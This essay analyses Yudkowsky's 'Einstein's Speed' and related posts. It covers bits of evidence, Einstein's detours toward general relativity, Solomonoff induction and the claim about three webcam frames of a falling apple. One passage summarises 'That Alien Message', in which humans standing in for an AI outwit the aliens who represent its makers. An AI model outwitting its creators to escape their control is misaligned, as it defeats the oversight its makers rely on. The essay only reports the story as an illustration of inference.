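# Yudkowsky's "Einstein's Speed" and how far ideal reasoning can go on scant evidence

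## What does "Einstein's Speed" argue?

*Einstein's Speed* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality. Yudkowsky argues that Albert Einstein found the correct theory of gravity, general relativity, with almost no new data because he drew more from the evidence he already had than the rules of science require. The essay appeared on 21 May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose primary authors, according to the EA Forum, were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

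"Einstein's Speed" belongs to a long series of essays that starts from quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky believes that physicists had sufficient grounds decades ago to accept the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, and in the later essays he asks why so many of them did not. His answer, summarized in his guide to the series, *The Quantum Physics Sequence* (2008), is that science and Bayesian reasoning are different and sometimes disagree. By science he means a set of social rules. People may pursue any untested idea, but it needs experimental proof before it counts as public knowledge, so that public knowledge does not depend on trusting individuals to reason well. Bayesian reasoning means assigning probabilities to hypotheses and revising them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. By that standard, a given body of evidence supports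 exactly one degree of belief, whether or not anyone has run the decisive experiment.

Yudkowsky sets up the argument in the previous day's essay, *Faster Than Science* (2008). Scientists have to choose which ideas to test, and the rules of science don't specify how. He imagines a scientist who takes hypotheses from a robot-controlled Ouija board fed with the digits of pi. The rules would allow this if the hypotheses kept passing their tests, but in practice the board would never produce a good theory because there are far too many bad ones. Scientists at the frontier must therefore be doing much better than guessing, and for a while they rationally know things that science has not yet confirmed. Einstein is Yudkowsky's main example of such a scientist.

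### General relativity and the closed room

In Newton's physics, gravity is a force that pulls bodies towards one another. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, matter and energy curve spacetime (the three dimensions of space together with time), and a freely moving body follows the straightest path through it. The Earth circles the Sun because the straightest path near the Sun is an orbit. Within the solar system, the two theories' predictions differ only in small effects. One is the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, called its perihelion advance, of which Newton's theory leaves about 43 seconds of arc per century unexplained. Another is the bending of starlight near the Sun, which British astronomers set out to measure at the eclipse of 1919.

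The theory grew from the equivalence principle, which holds that in a small enough region nobody can tell the effects of gravity from those of acceleration. A person who drops a ball in a windowless room cannot tell from its motion whether the room is on the Earth or in a rocket accelerating through empty space. This is true because all bodies fall at the same rate, which means that the mass that resists a push (inertial mass) equals the mass on which gravity acts (gravitational mass). In Newton's theory that equality is a coincidence, but it has to hold if a falling body is following the straightest path.

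Yudkowsky describes Einstein's route to general relativity as a series of thoughts about closed rooms. It seemed unreasonable to Einstein that someone shut in a room could measure how fast the room was moving, yet Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism contain an apparently absolute speed, the speed of light. So he rebuilt physics to leave only relative speeds, which gave him special relativity. Then he tried to do the same for acceleration. He took the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a clue that gravity is a kind of inertia, required the new theory to agree with special relativity and to conserve energy and momentum, and spent several years learning the mathematics of curved spacetime. He then wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted, some of which nobody had ever observed. In Yudkowsky's account, he worked out Mercury's orbit only after this,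 and found the missing advance.

The essay's account of Einstein is imprecise in places. Yudkowsky has Einstein deny any difference between a room accelerating one way and a universe accelerating the other, which goes further than the equivalence principle; a commenter objected that people can measure acceleration from inside the room. Another commenter brought up Einstein's long detour between 1913 and 1915 and said that a wrong figure for Mercury helped end it, and Yudkowsky answered, "Correction accepted." Errors of detail need not undermine his argument, but it does depend on the claim that Einstein got his equations mainly from something other than measurements of gravity.

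### Learning what laws are like

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a hypothesis space, the set of all candidate theories, and gives each candidate a prior, its probability before considering the evidence. An Occam prior gives simpler hypotheses more probability. If the hypothesis space is every equation that might describe gravity, and the evidence is a few facts about falling bodies and planets, an enormous number of equations will fit, and it seems inexplicable that anyone could pick the right one.

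Yudkowsky argues that Einstein drew on much broader evidence than that. Einstein looked at what the known laws of physics had in common and asked what law of gravity would fit the same pattern. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the character of physical law, and writes that Einstein "learned the alphabet in which physics was written". In terms of probability, the known laws updated a prior over kinds of law, and the updated prior favoured a few equations for gravity over a vast number of others. This is still induction from experience, because the experiments behind Maxwell's equations were also indirect evidence about gravity.

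Suppose, for illustration, that there are a billion candidate equations for gravity, and only a thousand have the symmetries and conservation laws found everywhere else in physics. A reasoner who is sure that gravity shares those features can narrow the candidates by a factor of a million before observing any planets. But if gravity lacks them, the reasoner has discarded the right equation. Yudkowsky admits that nobody knows where the laws of physics come from, but he takes Einstein's success as proof that the laws have enough in common to predict one from others. Einstein's success proves that this can happen, but it is weak support for expecting it to happen again, because it is a single case picked for having turned out well.

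Yudkowsky describes an alternate Earth where physicists keep the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and believe that it physically distorts moving bodies, making them contract. They explain Mercury's orbit by adding a corrective factor to Newton's law. Decades later, they find that atomic clocks on aeroplanes run slightly fast, and they add another factor. They keep adding factors until somebody unifies them all into the simple equations of general relativity. The people of that Earth would insist that nobody could have found the equations from Mercury alone, since many ad hoc theories fit its orbit. They would be right that many such theories fit, but in Yudkowsky's view they mistake the amount of data they happened to need for the amount the problem requires. The story is imaginary, so it cannot show how little data would have been enough, but it does show why the historical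 record is a poor guide to that.

### Twenty-seven bits

The arithmetic behind the argument comes from an older essay, Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). It measures evidence in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis or, equivalently, halves the number of equally likely candidates. Suppose there are 100 million equally likely theories and one of them is true. A test that a false theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of passing, which is worth about 20 bits, sounds severe. Yet it lets about a hundred of the 100 million through, and the true theory is just one of that hundred. To give the true theory better than even odds takes about 27 bits, because 2 to the power of 27 is roughly 134 million. For the same 100 million candidates the figures run as follows:

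| Bits of evidence | Odds on the true theory | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 to 763 | 0.13% |
| 20 | 1 to 95 | 1% |
| 27 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 30 | 11 to 1 | 91% |
| 34 | 172 to 1 | 99.4% |

Most of the evidence, then, is needed to find the right theory in the first place. *Faster Than Science* gives the example of a space of about 4 billion equations, where picking one out takes 32 bits. Raising the true equation to a probability of 10 per cent takes almost 29 bits of evidence, and getting from there to 90 per cent takes only a little over 6 more. Yudkowsky argues that reaching the first stage by a hunch requires just as much evidence, because a hunch is a process in a brain, and a brain cannot reliably single out one target in a million on less evidence than the task requires.

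Yudkowsky concludes from this that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out the equations of general relativity when he first thought of them. If that took 29.3 bits, it would be an odd coincidence for his reading in physics to have supplied 29.5 bits, just enough to make the theory slightly more likely than not. It is far more likely that he had well over what he needed, and so had grounds to be nearly certain before any eclipse observations.

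The figure of 100 million is only illustrative, because nobody has counted the possible theories of gravity. A commenter, Tom McCabe, thought the real number was small: once a physicist describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, a few common-sense requirements leave hardly any choice of equation. Yudkowsky replied that requirements which fix the answer are the evidence he was talking about. Another commenter added that the bits of evidence were needed to choose that mathematical framework, which seems right. If so, the bits are hard to count, because no one has a list of the frameworks Einstein might have chosen instead.

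The step from finding a theory to having evidence to spare is also weak, because it assumes that the evidence arrives all at once, in an unknown amount. If it arrives gradually, a theorist may well notice a theory when it is only slightly better supported than its rivals. When MinibearRex (2011) reopened the discussion of *Einstein's Arrogance* on LessWrong, the commenter JoshuaZ gave examples of both cases. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravity fitted so much evidence at once that anyone who saw them could hardly doubt them. But the idea that burning things take something from the air began with about as much support as the rival theory that they give off a substance called phlogiston, and chemists needed many careful weighings to settle the matter.

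### The remark about the good Lord

*Einstein's Arrogance* opens with Yudkowsky's version of a famous anecdote, in which a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the eclipse measurements failed to match his theory. Einstein answered that he would "feel sorry for the good Lord", because the theory was correct. The question actually came from a student, Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, after news had arrived that the measurements confirmed the theory. A 2003 mailing-list post, *Einstein, Hawking, and a myth about relativity*, retells the scene from her 1980 book, in which Einstein showed her the telegram and she asked what he would have said without such a confirmation. The *Introduction to Volume 9* of Einstein's papers also cites a 1957 typescript of hers, so even her earlier account dates from almost four decades after the conversation.

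That makes the remark weak evidence of defiance. Hentschel (1992), in *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments*, describes Einstein as eager for the tests. In 1913 Einstein told the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that theory alone could not decide between his approach and Gunnar Nordström's rival one, and that the next eclipse would have to. Hentschel also finds that Einstein refused to patch his theories when results went against them, but was ready to abandon them if the contrary evidence became irrefutable. That confidence is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, but it does not mean Einstein thought experiment was unnecessary.

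A careful Bayesian could not have given the eclipse results much weight. Yudkowsky notes that the measurement was too imprecise to be reliable and favoured Einstein essentially by luck, and Earman and Glymour (1980) found that the expeditions' results conflicted when taken at face value.

### Was Einstein a lucky draw?

Robin Hanson raised the main objection in the comments under *Einstein's Arrogance*. He said that most theorists believe they have the right theory, and most of them are wrong. Einstein was right, but he might have been "a lucky draw from the same process".

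To estimate roughly what luck could do, suppose 1,000 theorists guess independently, each with a one in a thousand chance of being right. On average one of them will be, and that success owes about 10 bits to luck, since 2 to the power of 10 is about a thousand. If there are 100 million possible theories, 17 bits of evidence per theorist would then be enough to produce one winner on average. The winner would have been justified in being only about 0.13 per cent confident, but would look to later generations just like someone who had known all along. Ten bits is more than it takes to move from 10 per cent to 90 per cent confidence, so with this much luck a theorist could find the right theory without having good reason to be sure of it.

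Yudkowsky answered that he had chosen Einstein because Einstein had "already been 'lucky' once", with special relativity, and that even a remote chance of being right takes a lot of evidence. He pointed out to another commenter that wrong guesses do not outnumber right ones by quintillions. If there are ten wrong guesses for each right one, the people who guessed right must have had massive evidence. *Einstein's Speed* repeats that the space of theories is too large to find the right one by pure chance, and that Einstein succeeded several times in a row. If 1,000 theorists each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right each time, the expected number who were right twice would be 0.001.

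This rules out pure luck, but Hanson's objection requires only a few bits of luck. The wins were also not independent, because general relativity extends special relativity and came from the same habits of thought. The essay seems to count Einstein's quarrel with Niels Bohr over quantum mechanics as another win, which will persuade only readers who share Yudkowsky's view of that subject. How much luck to allow for depends on who counts as a guesser. Few people were building rival theories of gravity in 1913, and ten competitors would account for little more than 3 bits. But Yudkowsky could take his example from the whole history of science, which includes a great many confident theorists.

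Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He warns of what he calls a priority bias. History remembers whoever reached the truth first, and that person often reasoned from the least evidence, but this doesn't make such reasoning easy or reliable. He also reminds readers of famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed. William Thomson's 1867 theory that atoms are vortices in the ether is a good example. British physicists admired its elegance but had mostly abandoned it by the early 1890s. Yudkowsky advises people to gather all the evidence they can, and to rely on pure thought only where experiments are too expensive or dangerous. He suggests that those who want to get better at it practise on questions whose answers will come out later.

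"Einstein's Speed" barely discusses nonhuman minds. The only hint comes in the story of the alternate Earth, whose physicists declare that "not even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence" could have found general relativity from Mercury's orbit alone. Yudkowsky plainly means the reader to doubt them, but he doesn't argue against their claim until the next day's essay, "That Alien Message", where he uses even Einstein as an example of how inefficiently people use evidence.

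## Did Einstein really need so little evidence?

Yudkowsky's argument in *Einstein's Speed* relies on the claim that Einstein reasoned in his armchair for years and never went wrong in a way that only new experiments could have corrected. Historians who have studied Einstein's notebooks and letters describe a much less direct route. In the winter of 1912–13, Einstein wrote down nearly correct equations and rejected them, then spent more than two years defending wrong ones.

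### From free fall to the Zurich notebook

Einstein had the idea behind the equivalence principle in 1907, while working at the Bern patent office. A person in free fall does not feel their own weight, so gravity and acceleration must be closely related. From this he inferred that clocks run slower near a massive body and that gravity bends light. By 1912 he had a theory of gravitational fields that don't change with time, in which the speed of light varied from place to place. Weinstein (2023), in *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?*, notes that the theory's equation already included a term for the energy of the gravitational field itself.

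One varying number could not describe gravity in general. In the summer of 1912 Einstein asked Marcel Grossmann, an old classmate who had become a professor of mathematics, whether a suitable geometry existed. Grossmann came back the next day with Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. Its central object is the metric, a set of ten numbers at each point of spacetime from which one can calculate distances and times. Einstein still lacked field equations, which state how matter and energy determine the metric. He wanted them to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak and to conserve energy and momentum. He also wanted them to be generally covariant, meaning that they keep the same form whatever coordinates a physicist uses to label points in spacetime. He believed that general covariance would make all motion relative, including rotation.

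His notes from that winter, known as the Zurich notebook, contain two near misses. One is an equation for weak gravity that closely resembles the weak-field form of the final theory. According to Weinstein, Einstein dropped it because it clashed with a condition he had placed on the metric to keep energy conserved. The other is part of a measure of curvature. Einstein wrote Grossmann's name above the measure and labelled this part the "probable gravitation tensor". In Physics Today (2015), the historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn identify this tensor as the basis of the equations he published on 4 November 1915, three weeks before the final ones.

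Why did he give these up? John Norton, quoted in Slashdot's *How Einstein Lost His Bearings, and With Them, General Relativity*, says that Einstein wrongly convinced himself in 1913 that his theory could not handle weak gravity, and calls this "just a bizarre mistake". Janssen and Renn make his rejection of the second set easier to understand. To compare such equations with Newton's law, a physicist picks coordinates in which most of the terms vanish. Physicists today choose whichever coordinates suit the problem, but Einstein made his choice a permanent part of the theory, and it excluded rotating coordinates. As a result, he could not treat the centrifugal force on a merry-go-round as a kind of gravity, which the full equations would have allowed. He had imposed this restriction himself and needed no measurement to remove it.

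### A wrong theory, well defended

In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published the Entwurf ("outline" or "draft") theory instead. It has all the basic mathematical elements of general relativity except the right field equations. Einstein arrived at the Entwurf equations largely by analogy with electromagnetism. An electrostatic field is the rate at which a potential changes from place to place, with the sign reversed, and he defined the gravitational field from the metric in the same way. Yudkowsky credits Einstein with learning the character of physical law from other laws. Einstein clearly did so here, but it led him to the wrong equations. In November 1915 he called his definition of the field "a fateful prejudice".

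The Entwurf equations are not generally covariant, which troubled Einstein until August 1913, when he found what looked like a proof that no acceptable theory could be. The proof, called the hole argument, concerns a region of spacetime (the hole) that contains no matter but is surrounded by matter whose distribution is known. If the equations hold in all coordinates, shifting a solution around inside the hole without changing anything outside produces another solution. The matter outside therefore seems not to determine what happens inside. The usual answer today is that both solutions describe the same physical situation, because the points of empty spacetime have no identity apart from the metric.

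In 1914 Einstein added an argument that energy conservation limits the permissible coordinates, and that this limit singles out the Entwurf equations. He now thought he had proved that the right kind of theory was impossible and that the Entwurf theory, which was wrong, was the only choice. Janssen and Renn see his growing confidence in the title of his long paper from that year, which uses "general theory of relativity" instead of the more cautious "generalized theory of relativity".

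Einstein had earlier used the same principles and been confident of equations that were wrong. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's inference that Einstein, having found the right equations, probably had more evidence than he needed. His confidence in 1915 was better founded, but he could hardly have shown that by how sure he felt.

### Eighteen seconds of arc

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, corrected Yudkowsky about this detour in a comment, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Aaronson said that the prediction for Mercury was off by a factor of two, and that this was one of the main reasons Einstein returned to general covariance. Yudkowsky added that Einstein was not even close to being a Bayesian superintelligence. The later book version of *Einstein's Speed* still includes the claim that Einstein made no such mistakes.

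That correction also needs correcting, because Einstein had known the bad figure since 1913. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, reconstruct the calculation from about 50 pages of notes that he made with his friend Michele Besso, mostly in June of that year. Einstein and Besso first got an advance of 1,821 seconds of arc per century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets combined. Einstein wrote "independently checked" next to it. They had used a solar mass ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, their result was a hundred times too large. Without that error, the result was 18 seconds, or five-twelfths of what general relativity gives. Astronomers at the time put the unexplained advance at 45 seconds, give or take 5.

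Einstein and Besso looked for another 25 seconds or so in the effect of the Sun's rotation, which turned out to be far too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the result and continued working on the theory. In December 1914 Johannes Droste, a student of the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, reported the same 18 seconds in a paper.

Janssen and Renn call Einstein's behaviour perfectly rational, because a prediction of 1,800 seconds would have refuted the theory, whereas 18 was merely disappointing. They are partly right. The shortfall of 27 seconds was more than five times the stated uncertainty, which would be strong evidence against the theory if nothing else were disturbing the planet. But astronomers had suggested that unseen matter near the Sun might be doing so, and Newton's theory left even more of the motion unexplained. Einstein had also considered a better theory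 in his notebook but rejected it, so he had none to switch to.

### Autumn 1915

Einstein gave up the Entwurf theory after his theoretical arguments for it failed. In September 1915 he checked again whether the theory allowed him to treat the forces in a rotating frame as gravity, as he had long believed it did, and found that it didn't. In October he discovered that his argument for the uniqueness of its equations was fallacious.

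On 28 November he gave the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld three reasons for the change, in this order: the failure with rotation, the 18 seconds for Mercury and the faulty uniqueness argument. The order may not reflect their importance, and the timing is better evidence. He had known the Mercury figure for more than two years, which suggests that it did not make him abandon the theory by itself, but added to his reasons once he had other grounds for doubt.

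Yudkowsky's claim therefore partly survives if read narrowly. Einstein made serious mistakes, but no new observation was needed to expose them. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit had been known since 1859, and the rotation and uniqueness problems could have been found in 1913 by reasoning and calculation alone.

Einstein solved the problem by changing his definition of the gravitational field. He replaced the single rate of change of the metric with a sum of three such terms, called Christoffel symbols, and told Sommerfeld that this had been "the key to [the] solution". In the framework of the 1914 paper, the new definition yields the equations he had abandoned in the Zurich notebook. Janssen and Renn think he got back to them this way, through physics. Other historians think he went back to Riemann's mathematics first, and no surviving document shows which came first. Either way, he needed the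 mathematics to secure broad covariance and the physics to secure the conservation of energy and momentum.

Four papers followed on successive Thursdays in November. Einstein wrote them in some haste because he knew that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem. The first presented the notebook equations, which were broadly but not yet generally covariant. The second made them generally covariant by assuming that all matter consists of electromagnetic and gravitational fields. The third used the second paper's equations to derive Mercury's missing 43 seconds. The fourth, on 25 November, dropped the assumption about matter and added one term to the equations, which gave them their final form. Einstein had returned to general covariance, but none of the papers mentioned the hole argument, his own case against it. He found an answer to that argument only when others pressed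 him.

So Einstein calculated Mercury's orbit a week before he had the final equations, whereas the essay says he did it afterwards. But the result was not evidence for the last term in those equations, which makes a difference only where matter is present. Mercury moves through nearly empty space, so the third paper's calculation holds with or without the term. The main argument for adding it came from energy conservation. According to Janssen and Renn, the calculation did help Einstein drop an old assumption about the metric in a weak, unchanging field, which was also why the 1913 figure had come out so small.

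Yudkowsky's account is close to the simpler story that Einstein encouraged in old age. In 1954 Einstein wrote that the equations "could only be found by a purely formal principle (general covariance)". Janssen and Renn call such statements highly misleading as history.

### Three theories of gravity

Principles still left another serious candidate in 1913, from the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström. He described gravity with one number at each point of spacetime, where Einstein used ten. His theory agreed with special relativity, and bodies in it fell at the same rate. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it too could be written in generally covariant form, if one adds a condition that allows only a very simple kind of curvature.

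| | Bodies fall alike | Energy and momentum conserved | Generally covariant | Mercury's extra advance per century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordström (1913) | Yes | Yes | With an added condition | 7″ backwards | None |
| Entwurf (1913) | Yes | Yes | No | 18″ | 0.87″ |
| General relativity (1915) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 43″ | 1.75″ |

(The sign ″ stands for seconds of arc. The Entwurf figure for starlight is half the later one because in that theory the Sun's field slows clocks but, to a first approximation, leaves space flat.)

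Einstein's own standards were enough to rule out the Entwurf theory once he applied them correctly. Nordström's theory is harder to rule out without observation. It was consistent, met the usual demands and was simpler than Einstein's, so an Occam prior that counted only the quantities needed to describe gravity would have given it more weight. Einstein's main theoretical reason for wanting more was his hope of making all motion relative. The two theories are easy to tell apart by observation, because Nordström's predicts that Mercury's orbit turns the wrong way.

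Measuring starlight could also have shown that the Entwurf theory was wrong. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein’s Speed*, a 2012 repost of the essay for discussion, pointed out that astronomers planned to measure the bending of light between 1911 and 1915, and that a successful measurement would have contradicted Einstein's published prediction at the time. The outbreak of war stopped the best-known attempt, Erwin Freundlich's expedition to the Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914. An accurate measurement there would have been twice Einstein's figure. He might then have abandoned the Entwurf theory a year sooner, and people would now describe the episode as a success for experiment.

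### A principle the theory does not fulfil

General relativity does not make all motion relative, although the closed-room argument in *Einstein's Speed* would require it to. Einstein's hope for such a theory, which set him apart from Nordström, was therefore mistaken. Physics Today illustrates why with a map. The shortest route between two cities may look curved on one map and straight on another, but it is the shortest on both. Similarly, a physicist can describe spacetime in any coordinates, but freely falling bodies still follow the straightest paths and accelerated ones do not. The theory also permits an empty universe in which a spinning bucket of water would differ from one at rest. From late 1912 until late 1916, Einstein confused general covariance, the freedom to use any coordinates, with the relativity of all motion. Janssen and Renn call his success in November 1915 "an empty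 victory" in that respect.

The mistaken principle still helped Einstein. It led him towards a theory with ten numbers at each point, and it gave him the rotation test that the Entwurf theory failed. His success is therefore harder to attribute to correct inference from what he knew, because at least one of the constraints that narrowed his search was not a true feature of the laws of physics and led him in the right direction partly by luck.

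A later result favours Yudkowsky. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that a short list of conditions leaves almost no freedom in the field equations. Suppose that spacetime has four dimensions and that the metric alone describes gravity. Suppose also that the equations are generally covariant, contain nothing beyond second derivatives of the metric and conserve energy and momentum automatically. Then they must have the form

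G + Λg = κT

Here G is a measure of curvature called the Einstein tensor, g is the metric, and T describes matter and energy. Only the constants κ and Λ remain to be measured. κ follows from the strength of gravity in Newton's law, and Λ is the cosmological constant, which affects the expansion of the universe.

Tom McCabe's remark that a few requirements leave hardly any choice was therefore right, given the framework. Hilbert's work gives this a little historical support. Within months of hearing Einstein lecture on the Entwurf theory, he correctly chose the simplest measure of curvature as the starting point for his own equations. But he too accepted the hole argument at first, and restricted the coordinates because of it.

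Lovelock's theorem doesn't show which conditions to accept. In 1913 Einstein thought he had proved that general covariance was unacceptable. Physicists have since built theories that keep the other conditions but add a field alongside the metric, as Carl Brans and Robert Dicke did in 1961, and they largely set such theories aside only after precise measurements in the solar system. A reasoner who was certain of the conditions and saw all their consequences would have needed almost no data about gravity, but Einstein was wrong about some of the conditions and took years to see the consequences.

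### The search that failed

Einstein then tried to repeat the feat. From the 1920s until his death in 1955, he looked for a unified field theory, one set of equations for both gravity and electromagnetism, relying more and more on mathematical simplicity. He tried a fifth dimension, new kinds of geometry and a metric with extra components, but none of them worked. Janssen and Renn think that his misleading account of his work in 1915 served to justify this strategy, and that the race with Hilbert had helped turn him towards pure mathematics.

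A commenter under *Einstein's Speed* defended Einstein's unification project by saying that he lacked information about quantum physics that others worked out only in the 1940s. That may well be true, but it means that he did not have enough evidence and could not tell. For gravity, he had an exact and well-tested fact, that all bodies fall alike, which pointed straight to the geometry he needed. He had nothing comparable for unification. His failure there also bears on Hanson's suggestion that Einstein was a lucky draw, since it shows what he achieved with less evidence to guide him.

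Readers of the blog LessWrong took up the question again in December 2021, when the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi wrote about Yudkowsky's use of "deep knowledge", general principles that rule out most hypotheses in advance. One reader objected that Einstein's reasoning had narrowed a large space of theories to a small one but had not identified the right theory. Cutting thousands of candidates to four is a great achievement, the reader wrote, but a theorist with a three in four chance of being wrong shouldn't be trusted much. Shimi replied that Yudkowsky had probably overstated the case, but that the narrowing was still the larger feat, because checking a couple of numbers could settle the answer only if millions of other possibilities had already been ruled out.

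Measured in bits, Shimi is right, because going from 4,000 candidates to four takes about 10 bits and going from four to one takes only 2. Mercury's orbit could have supplied roughly those 2 bits. If the predictions of wrong theories were spread evenly from 50 seconds backwards to 50 forwards, one in ten would fall within 5 seconds of the observed 45 by chance. A match would therefore provide a little over 3 bits, raising the probability of one theory among four from 25 per cent to about 77 per cent. The reader's point is about those last few bits, without which even a brilliant theorist is more likely to be wrong than right.

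The reader was mainly worried about AI safety, where researchers may have to get things right before they can run the decisive experiment. Physicists get a great deal of data from everyday observation. For example, they don't need an instrument to rule out a theory of gravity in which things fall away from each other. People reasoning about future AI systems have fewer such checks, so they are less likely to notice if they are in the same position as Einstein in 1914.

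## How much could an ideal reasoner infer from a few observations?

Einstein needed years to see what followed from things he already knew. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky considers how little evidence a much better reasoner would need. Most of the essay is a story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. Stars start to change brightness, one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. People on Earth see a sequence of brights and dims, which can be read as ones and zeros. The sequence ends after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half.

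The sequence is a picture. The bits fall into groups of 32, neighbouring groups resemble each other, and the pattern roughly repeats after 512 groups, as it would at the start of a new row. The groups therefore form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns. After years of work, two explanations remain. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. To guard against theories that only fit the noise, the researchers show bright students the first 32 rows and have them predict the other 224.

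Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the objects in five dimensions and looks nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. Physicists work out equations of motion, then revise them heavily when the third grid reveals accelerations. The fourth grid adds little, and the next three look as expected. The people, who represent an AI, eventually outwit the aliens, who represent its makers.

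The story illustrates efficient inference but is not evidence that it would work, because Yudkowsky chose which theory would turn out right. The first three grids also contain more than 12 million bits, and the people interpret them using a whole civilisation's mathematics and physics. One early commenter objected that humans could analyse the signals only because they had grown up with far richer experience.

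### The claim about the apple

After the story, Yudkowsky claims that in the real world, a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might well rate Newton's theory as more probable, but Einstein's would already be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might even guess general relativity from the first frame, if that showed a bent blade of grass.

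Yudkowsky does not claim that three frames would be enough to believe general relativity. A LessWrong wiki summary, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* (2012), makes a weaker claim about the physics, in which a team of experts deduces something like Galileo's law of constant acceleration from one or two frames. But the apple's positions in two frames give only one average speed and no acceleration.

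### What one bit can carry

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. On average, one received bit cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If T is the true theory and B is the received bit, the information that B carries about T is

I(T; B) = H(B) − H(B | T) ≤ 1 bit

Here H(B) is the uncertainty about the bit before it arrives, and H(B | T) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the theory. A single surprising bit can exceed the limit. If a reasoner thinks a bit has one chance in a thousand of being a 1, a 1 can provide about 10 bits of evidence, but it arrives so rarely that the expected information is only about 0.01 bits. A bit statistically independent of the theory carries no information about it, and repeating a message adds no more.

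This limit is very loose. A modest webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits of colour per pixel, delivers over 7 million bits per frame, whereas the example in *Einstein's Arrogance* needed 27 bits. Yudkowsky's point is that a finite limit can still be enormous. However, almost all of those millions of bits could be irrelevant to gravity.

### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of evidence is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It is an uncomputable ideal of inference that considers every computable hypothesis, weights each by its simplicity and updates on all the data. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a hypothesis h the prior weight

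w(h) = 2^(−K(h))

where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes h on some fixed general-purpose computer. This is an Occam prior in which each extra bit of program halves the probability, so a longer hypothesis needs one more bit of evidence for each extra bit of length. To predict, the reasoner averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. The same prior arises, up to a constant factor, from running random bits as a program and asking how likely the output is to begin with the observed data.

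Solomonoff proved that such a reasoner predicts well. Suppose that some computable law μ, which may involve chance, generates a sequence of bits. At each step, compare the probability the reasoner gives to the next bit with the probability that μ gives it, and square the difference. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result: the expected total of these squares, over an endless sequence, is less than

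½ ln 2 × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ)

give or take a constant that does not depend on the data.

The true law starts with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so the reasoner's average always gives the data at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives them. In natural logarithms, the reasoner's log probability is therefore never more than K(μ) ln 2 below μ's. An error of size d adds at least 2d² to this gap on average, so the expected sum of squared errors is at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2. For a law that takes 1,000 bits to write down, that is about 347. The reasoner could expect to be wrong by 0.5 at most about 1,400 times, and its other predictions would then have to be almost exactly right.

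The bound limits the total error but does not determine when the errors occur. The program for μ also has to account for everything in the data, which for a webcam includes the lighting and the spots on the apple. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a complicated picture, about a million bits long, that repeats forever. The bound allows roughly a million errors in total, but after seeing the picture once the reasoner only has to copy it. Similarly, the best guide to the next webcam frame is mostly the last one, and knowing the law of gravity improves the prediction only slightly.

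The theorem also does not guarantee that the reasoner will find the true theory if another theory predicts the same data. For theories A and B and data D, Bayes's rule gives

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both theories give the data the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

### Three frames

A typical webcam takes 30 frames a second. Three frames give two average speeds, and the difference between them gives one estimate of the apple's acceleration. With t = 1/30 of a second between frames, the apple falls farther in the second interval than in the first by

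g t² = 9.8 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.011 metres

or about 1.1 centimetres. If the picture is a metre high and has 480 rows of pixels, that is about 5 pixels. This is not even a test of constant acceleration, because any three positions are consistent with it. A test would need a fourth frame.

At the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's predictions by a fraction of about GM/rc², where G is Newton's constant, c is the speed of light, and M and r are the Earth's mass and radius. This is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or just under one part in a billion. For 1.1 centimetres, the correction is about 8 trillionths of a metre, less than a tenth of the width of an atom and hundreds of millions of times smaller than a pixel. Even a perfect camera would not help much, because a reasoner who did not know the Earth's mass would attribute the difference to a slightly heavier planet.

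The frames therefore provide essentially no evidence for Einstein over Newton, and Yudkowsky's claim depends on the prior. If the shortest program for general relativity were 20 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, the odds against it would be about a million to one both before the first frame and after the third. Taken literally, the claim is trivially true of Solomonoff induction, which assigns a probability to every computable hypothesis before it receives any data. The claim is interesting only if general relativity ranks high enough for a reasoner with limited time to consider it. A single apple also cannot show that all bodies fall alike, which was the clue that helped Einstein most.

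### titotal's investigation

In April 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long investigation of the apple passage. titotal took it to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Yudkowsky claimed less than that, so refuting this version does not settle whether his own claim is right, though many of the objections apply to both.

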